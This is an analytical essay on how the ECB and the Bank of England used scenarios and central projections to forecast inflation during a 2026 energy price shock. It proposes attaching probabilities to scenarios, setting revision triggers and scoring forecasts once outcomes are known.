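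The June forecast of 3.0% for the whole year still looks good. Inflation averaged 3.4% from May to November, so it would have to average about 2.5% in the other five months for the forecast to be right. Outside forecasters, who expected 2.7% for 2026 in the ECB's third-quarter survey, were further off. For them to be right, inflation would have to average less than 1.8% in those five months, although the war affected three of them.

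### The ECB's March scenarios

In March the ECB (2026) published two scenarios alongside its baseline. For the scenarios, the staff began with the share of oil and liquefied gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz that the war might stop. They then used earlier estimates of how prices respond to lost supply to work out paths for oil and gas prices. The baseline followed futures prices, without an explicit assumption about how long the war would last.

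| | Baseline | Adverse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz flows lost, second quarter of 2026 | Not specified | 40% | 60% |
| Acute disruption lasts until | Not specified | Third quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Significant further damage to energy sites | Not specified | No | Yes |
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $90 | $119 | $145 |
| Peak gas price, per megawatt-hour | €50 | €87 | €106 |
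| Inflation in 2026 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Inflation in 2027 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Inflation in 2028 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Core inflation in 2027 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The two scenarios put inflation in 2028 on opposite sides of the baseline. In the adverse scenario, energy prices have fallen back by then, which pulls inflation below target. In the severe scenario, energy prices are still high, and wages and other prices have responded strongly. Someone who knew only that the war would go worse than the baseline assumed could not have told whether inflation in 2028 would be too high or too low.

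The staff also assumed that energy costs would affect other prices more strongly than usual. They estimate that in 2021-22 a 10% rise in a combined index of oil and gas prices raised consumer prices by about 1.3% when the effect peaked, much more than their standard models imply. They set the response at roughly a third of that in the adverse scenario and two-thirds in the severe one, so a 50% rise in energy prices would raise consumer prices by about 2.2% and 4.3% respectively. To produce these responses, they strengthened the model's links from energy costs to core prices, from past inflation to wages, and from current inflation to long-run expectations.

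The June projections show how much this assumption matters. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026) took the energy paths for its scenarios from option prices. The staff also ran the same paths through their standard models without the stronger response. The table shows how much each version adds to inflation in 2027, in percentage points.

| Energy path | Energy prices alone | Full scenario |
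|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile (adverse) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 95th percentile (severe) | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The additional assumptions barely change the adverse scenario but add almost a point to the severe one. The comparison is approximate because the staff used several models for the first column and one for the second. The full scenarios also include a rise in financial uncertainty, which lowers demand.

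None of the scenarios includes a policy response beyond those in the baseline. Interest rates follow the path that markets expected, and governments introduce no further energy support. This helps isolate the effect of the shock, but it makes the severe scenario an unlikely forecast. In the March version of that scenario, the economy grows by 1.9% in 2028, compared with 1.4% in the baseline. This is partly because people expect more inflation while interest rates stay on the same path, which lowers the real cost of borrowing. The ECB would almost certainly raise rates in that situation, and both growth and inflation would be lower.

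### What the 2025 strategy assessment changed

The March scenarios followed recommendations from the ECB's 2025 assessment of its monetary policy strategy. In that assessment, the ECB concluded that large shocks can affect inflation disproportionately, partly through second-round effects, and that scenarios are an important way to communicate when uncertainty is high.

For the forecasts themselves, the assessment also recommended more detailed energy models that include refining margins, regular reviews of the bank's models, and openness about errors. It recommended shortening the time between collecting market prices and publishing the forecast when important news arrives late. The staff did this in March, as the war changed oil prices from week to week.

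The ECB now publishes a review of its forecast errors every June. In 2026 the staff found that unexpected changes in energy prices accounted for about 70% of the short-term inflation error in the first quarter. They also warned that if their estimate for the second quarter was right, inflation would be 1.5 percentage points above the forecast made a year earlier. Scenarios published in March could not have reduced that error, because the forecast was already nine months old by then.

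### The Bank of England's three scenarios

In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central projection. According to Taylor, the only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its projection with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow futures | Similar peak, but stay higher | Rise sharply and stay high |
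| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Much stronger |
| Peak inflation | A little over 3.5% | A little over 3.5% | Over 6% |
| Inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

In Scenario A, households also cut their spending by more than they usually do when incomes fall. All three scenarios used the interest-rate path implied by markets, but the Bank also calculated the rates that several simple policy rules would give in each case. Almost all the rules gave higher rates than they had for the February forecast. In Scenario C, they gave rates well above the market path.

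By July oil had fallen from about $100 a barrel to $78, and the Bank of England restored its central projection, alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one. It expected inflation of 3.2% at the end of 2026. Then the conflict escalated again. In the weeks before the November report, oil averaged $108, and gas futures were about 65% higher than in July. The Bank now expected inflation to peak at 4.9% in mid-2027 (Resolution Foundation, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*). The November report kept a central projection and added two scenarios, one with another surge in energy prices and one with weaker demand.

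The Bank's short-term forecasts missed in both directions. Inflation in June was 2.6%, 0.4 percentage points below the April forecast, mainly because food prices rose less than expected. In September it was 3.5%, 0.4 points above the July forecast, mainly because motor fuel prices rose when the Bank had expected them to fall. The April forecast of 3.3% for the third quarter was closer to September's figure than the July forecast was, because the July forecast used oil prices from a lull in the war.

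The same lull lowered the Bank's July outlook for 2027. By November, after allowing for the Budget measures, the staff had raised their estimate of the direct effect of energy prices in the second quarter of 2027 by 1.1 percentage points since July. April's Scenario C, with a peak above 6%, had covered this later outlook. A forecaster who builds scenarios around current energy prices will tend to produce mild ones when prices are low, even if the war could easily flare up again.

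The staff were right in April that most of the extra inflation would come from energy's direct effect, which added 0.8 points on average in the second quarter compared with the February forecast. They also expected the indirect effect to add about a third of a point in the third quarter, but by November they could find little sign of it, partly because of firms' fixed-price contracts and lower profit margins.

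### What the spring scenarios left out

All three of the ECB's March paths had oil prices peaking in the second quarter of 2026 and then declining. The paths differed in the size and duration of the shock, but none included a second rise. Oil prices fell by the summer but rose again in the autumn. Euro area energy inflation fell from 10.8% in May to 8.5% in June, then reached 21.0% in October.

They also assumed that other prices would respond more strongly when energy prices were higher. In the first nine months of the war, energy became very expensive but other prices responded little. In a note quoted by Xinhua, Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, wrote that euro area core inflation in November was back at its February level. He added that firms were still absorbing most of their higher energy costs but might only be delaying price rises.

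Taylor arranges the Bank of England's three April scenarios, A, B and C, in a grid that shows which combinations are missing. He adds T, the central projection that the Bank would normally have published, and M, from a speech by his colleague Greene.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures | A | T | |
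| Stay higher for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply and stay high | | | C |

In November, Britain had high energy prices and few signs of second-round effects so far, which put it closest to the empty cells at the lower left.

The published scenarios lie on the diagonal, so readers cannot tell how much of the extra inflation in C comes from energy and how much from second-round effects. Suppose inflation rises by the increase in energy prices multiplied by a pass-through rate:

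| | Pass-through of 0.05 | Pass-through of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices up 20% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Energy prices up 60% | 3 points | 6 points |

Going from the top left to the bottom right adds 5 points. The larger energy shock alone adds 2, the stronger pass-through alone adds 1, and the other 2 appear only when both happen. Readers can't see this breakdown if a forecaster publishes only those two corner cases.

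Taylor partly defends the diagonal, because a larger energy shock may itself cause workers and firms to respond more strongly, which would make some of the empty cells unlikely. Second-round effects also make little difference in the first year, so the weak response up to November doesn't prove that the pessimistic scenarios paired the wrong assumptions.

### The case for scenarios

A single forecast path can look far more certain than it is. In March 2026, a central projection for the euro area depended on whether ships could pass through one strait, and forecast errors from earlier years were little help in judging that risk. Scenarios make this dependence explicit. They also let forecasters vary both the size of the shock and how strongly it passes through to prices, which a range based on past errors does not allow.

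Scenarios can also show how a central bank would respond. The Bank of England's policy rules gave a different interest-rate path for each of its April scenarios. Taylor reports that market participants in a Bank survey expected Bank Rate to differ between scenarios A, B and C, and that their answers were broadly in line with his own view of how the Bank would react. Investors who understand how the Bank would respond in each scenario can adjust as the war develops without waiting for the next forecast.

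Another argument is that a central bank may not need probabilities if the same decision is right in every scenario. Funds Society's *ECB raises interest rates by 25 basis points* reports that the ECB called its June rate rise appropriate across its scenarios. Its president, Christine Lagarde, repeated the argument after the September rise, according to Il Foglio.

This works for a small step but not for a whole policy. In the ECB's June scenarios, inflation in 2027 ranges from 1.8% in the milder one to 5.3% in the severe one, and no single path for interest rates suits both. Even the small step is debatable in the milder scenario, where inflation is below target in 2027 and 2028 if interest rates follow the path that markets expected. When a central bank decides how far to raise rates, it gives some weight to each scenario, whether or not it publishes the weights.

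### Taylor's defence of the central projection

Taylor argues that scenarios, unlike a central projection with a fan chart, don't give the probabilities of different outcomes, anchor people's expectations, or show what the bank considers most likely. Taylor also notes that removing the fan chart doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

He also points out that every scenario starts from a central case. He writes the forecast *F* as a function of the input data *D* and the model *M*. A scenario changes one or both:

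$$F = f(D;\,M) \qquad\qquad dF = f_D\,dD + f_M\,dM$$

A higher oil path is a change in *D*, and stronger wage demands are a change in *M*. Either way, the forecaster adds the change to an existing forecast, so any error in that forecast carries over to every scenario. The equation holds only for small changes. After a large shock, the two kinds of change also multiply each other, as in the pass-through example.

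In April the staff could produce such a forecast. Scenario T used futures prices for energy and the usual judgement about second-round effects, and its inflation path lay between those in scenarios A and B. Taylor thinks that if a central bank doesn't publish its central view, markets and commentators will supply their own.

The evidence that leaving out the central forecast harmed expectations is weak. In late June, almost two months after the April report, Taylor himself said that markets saw no medium-term threat to the inflation target. But that was a short period, and the evidence came from professional investors, who already knew the target and could estimate the missing forecast themselves. Households might react differently if a bank withheld its central forecast for longer.

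His point about probabilities is much stronger. He revealed that the staff had set Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices implied by options. A reader who saw three lines on a chart might have given each an equal chance, and so expected peak inflation of about 4.4%. Giving C a 5% weight lowers the expected peak to about 3.7%, a difference large enough to affect a pay claim or a mortgage decision.

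Taylor would still publish scenarios, but with guidance on their probabilities. He praises the ECB for keeping a library of scenarios ready for new risks. By November the Bank of England had also returned to a central projection with scenarios beside it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to publish probabilities.

### How readers understand each format

In the experiments by McMahon and colleagues, fan charts best conveyed both a forecast and its uncertainty. The evidence on scenarios is less direct. The Bank's survey suggests that professionals can use them as intended. Other readers may not, and Taylor repeats Charles Goodhart's warning that when the number of scenarios is odd, people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. In April that would have been Scenario B, in which energy prices stay higher than in the Bank's traditional central case.

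Scenarios tend to get less attention when a report also gives a central projection. The November report had one projection and two scenarios, but the headline in Financial News mentioned a "5% inflation forecast", the Resolution Foundation's gave the peak of 4.9%, and neither mentioned another possible outcome. Two headlines are little evidence, but they match what Bernanke found about press coverage of fan charts. Forecasters who want the public to know about the uncertainty should therefore put it in the same sentence as the main number, for example "about 5%, with a one in six chance of more than 6%".

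### Giving the scenarios probabilities

Scenarios and fan charts can be combined. The forecaster gives each scenario a probability, draws a distribution around it to represent ordinary forecast errors, and adds the distributions together. If scenario *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and mean inflation *m<sub>i</sub>*, and every scenario has the same spread *s*, then

$$\text{mean} = \sum_i p_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = s^2 + \sum_i p_i\,(m_i - \text{mean})^2$$

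The variance has two parts: ordinary errors within each scenario, and uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Suppose a forecaster considers three outcomes for a war, with a spread of 0.8 percentage points within each:

| Scenario | Probability | Mean inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The war ends soon | 50% | 2% |
| It continues at a low level | 35% | 3% |
| It escalates | 15% | 5% |

The mean is 0.5 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 5, or 2.8%. The variance is 0.64 from ordinary errors plus 1.06 from the differences between scenarios, or 1.70 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Uncertainty about the war accounts for more than 60% of the variance.

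A forecaster could instead publish a single normal curve with the same mean and spread. The two distributions agree in some places and differ in others:

| Chance that inflation is | Three scenarios | Single normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Above 4% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Above 5.5% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The normal curve understates the risk of very high inflation by half and overstates the risk of very low inflation. Nearly all of the 4% chance that inflation exceeds 5.5% comes from the escalation scenario, where the chance is 27%. The most likely scenario, in which the war ends soon, is also a poor basis for policy. Inflation is on target in that scenario, but the combined distribution of all three scenarios averages 0.8 points above target.

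The result depends heavily on the probability of escalation. If the forecaster lowers it from 15% to 5% and adds the difference to the probability of an early end, the mean falls to 2.5% and the chance of inflation above 5.5% falls to 1.4%. If the forecaster instead raises it to 25% and lowers the probability of an early end to match, the mean rises to 3.1% and the chance of inflation above 5.5% rises to 6.7%. A forecaster who can't choose between these figures can publish both as a range, which is still more informative than an unweighted scenario.

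To assign probabilities to scenarios, a forecaster has to define each one as a group of similar outcomes, because the chance that oil prices follow any exact path is practically zero. The groups must cover every possibility without overlapping. For example, the three scenarios could be an average oil price over the next year of below $80, between $80 and $120, or above $120.

The ECB's June scenarios allow a rough estimate of average expected inflation, because their energy paths came from the 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles implied by option prices. If the baseline is the 50th percentile and each path represents the energy prices closest to it, the weights are 37.5% for the milder scenario, 25% for the baseline, 22.5% for the adverse scenario and 15% for the severe one. The weighted average for inflation in 2027 is then 2.7%, compared with 2.3% in the baseline. This is probably too high,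 since option prices exaggerate the chance of expensive energy when investors fear it, and the scenarios leave out any further policy response. But even a much smaller gap would show that the baseline was below the average of the possible outcomes.

Bernanke's objection to the Bank of England's fan charts also applies to scenario weights, because much of the weighting depends on judgement. Publishing the weights lets outsiders challenge them, though it doesn't make them more accurate. If committee members disagree, the committee can publish the range of their probabilities. Bank staff are preparing a paper on "scenario synthesis", according to Taylor's list of references.

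### What a forecaster should publish

The forecaster should first state the assumed paths for oil prices, gas prices and interest rates, the dates of the market prices behind them, and any government measures included. Readers can then see when the forecast is out of date. The ECB and the Bank of England already do most of this.

The sensitivities come next, and they let readers update the forecast themselves. One example is the ECB's June calculation for energy prices that stay at their May level. A complete set would change energy prices alone, pass-through alone, and both together, which would have filled the empty cells in Taylor's grid.

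The forecaster should then give a probability for each group of outcomes, and for a few thresholds that matter to users, such as inflation above 4% in a year's time. Each probability should refer to a fixed date, because a claim like "inflation could exceed 5%" can't be checked without one.

Triggers for revision are events that the forecaster names in advance, together with their effect on the probabilities. Suppose the forecaster in the example thinks that the chance of the strait still being mostly closed after three months is 10% if the war is going to end soon, 50% if it will continue at a low level, and 90% if it will escalate. Multiplying each figure by the scenario's probability and adding them up gives an overall chance of 36%. If the strait is still mostly closed, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

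| Scenario | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war ends soon | 50% | 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.36 | 13.9% |
| It continues at a low level | 35% | 0.35 × 0.50 / 0.36 | 48.6% |
| It escalates | 15% | 0.15 × 0.90 / 0.36 | 37.5% |

Mean inflation rises from 2.8% to 3.6%, and the chance of inflation above 5.5% rises from 4% to 10%. If the forecaster publishes these numbers three months early, readers will know how to interpret the news when it comes, and the forecaster can't quietly ignore it. The Bank's list of indicators for second-round effects could work the same way if the staff stated which readings would change their probabilities and by how much.

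Finally, the forecaster should score the forecast once the outcome is known. Rerunning the model with actual energy prices tests the assumed links between energy and inflation, while the log score tests the probabilities. If inflation in the example turns out to be 5%, the three-scenario distribution scores −2.5 and the single normal curve −2.6, where higher is better. At 2%, the scores are −1.1 and −1.4. But at 3.5%, which lies between two of the scenarios, the normal curve scores better, with −1.3 against −1.6. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which method is better, and two-year forecasts produce new evidence slowly.

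Forecasters can build a track record faster by also giving probabilities for nearer events, such as whether oil will average more than $100 next quarter or whether Ofgem will raise its price cap by more than 10%. A dozen such forecasts each quarter would produce almost a hundred results in two years. The results would not be independent, since one escalation of the war could decide many of them at once. But forecasters could still check whether events they called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time, long before enough two-year inflation forecasts had come due.
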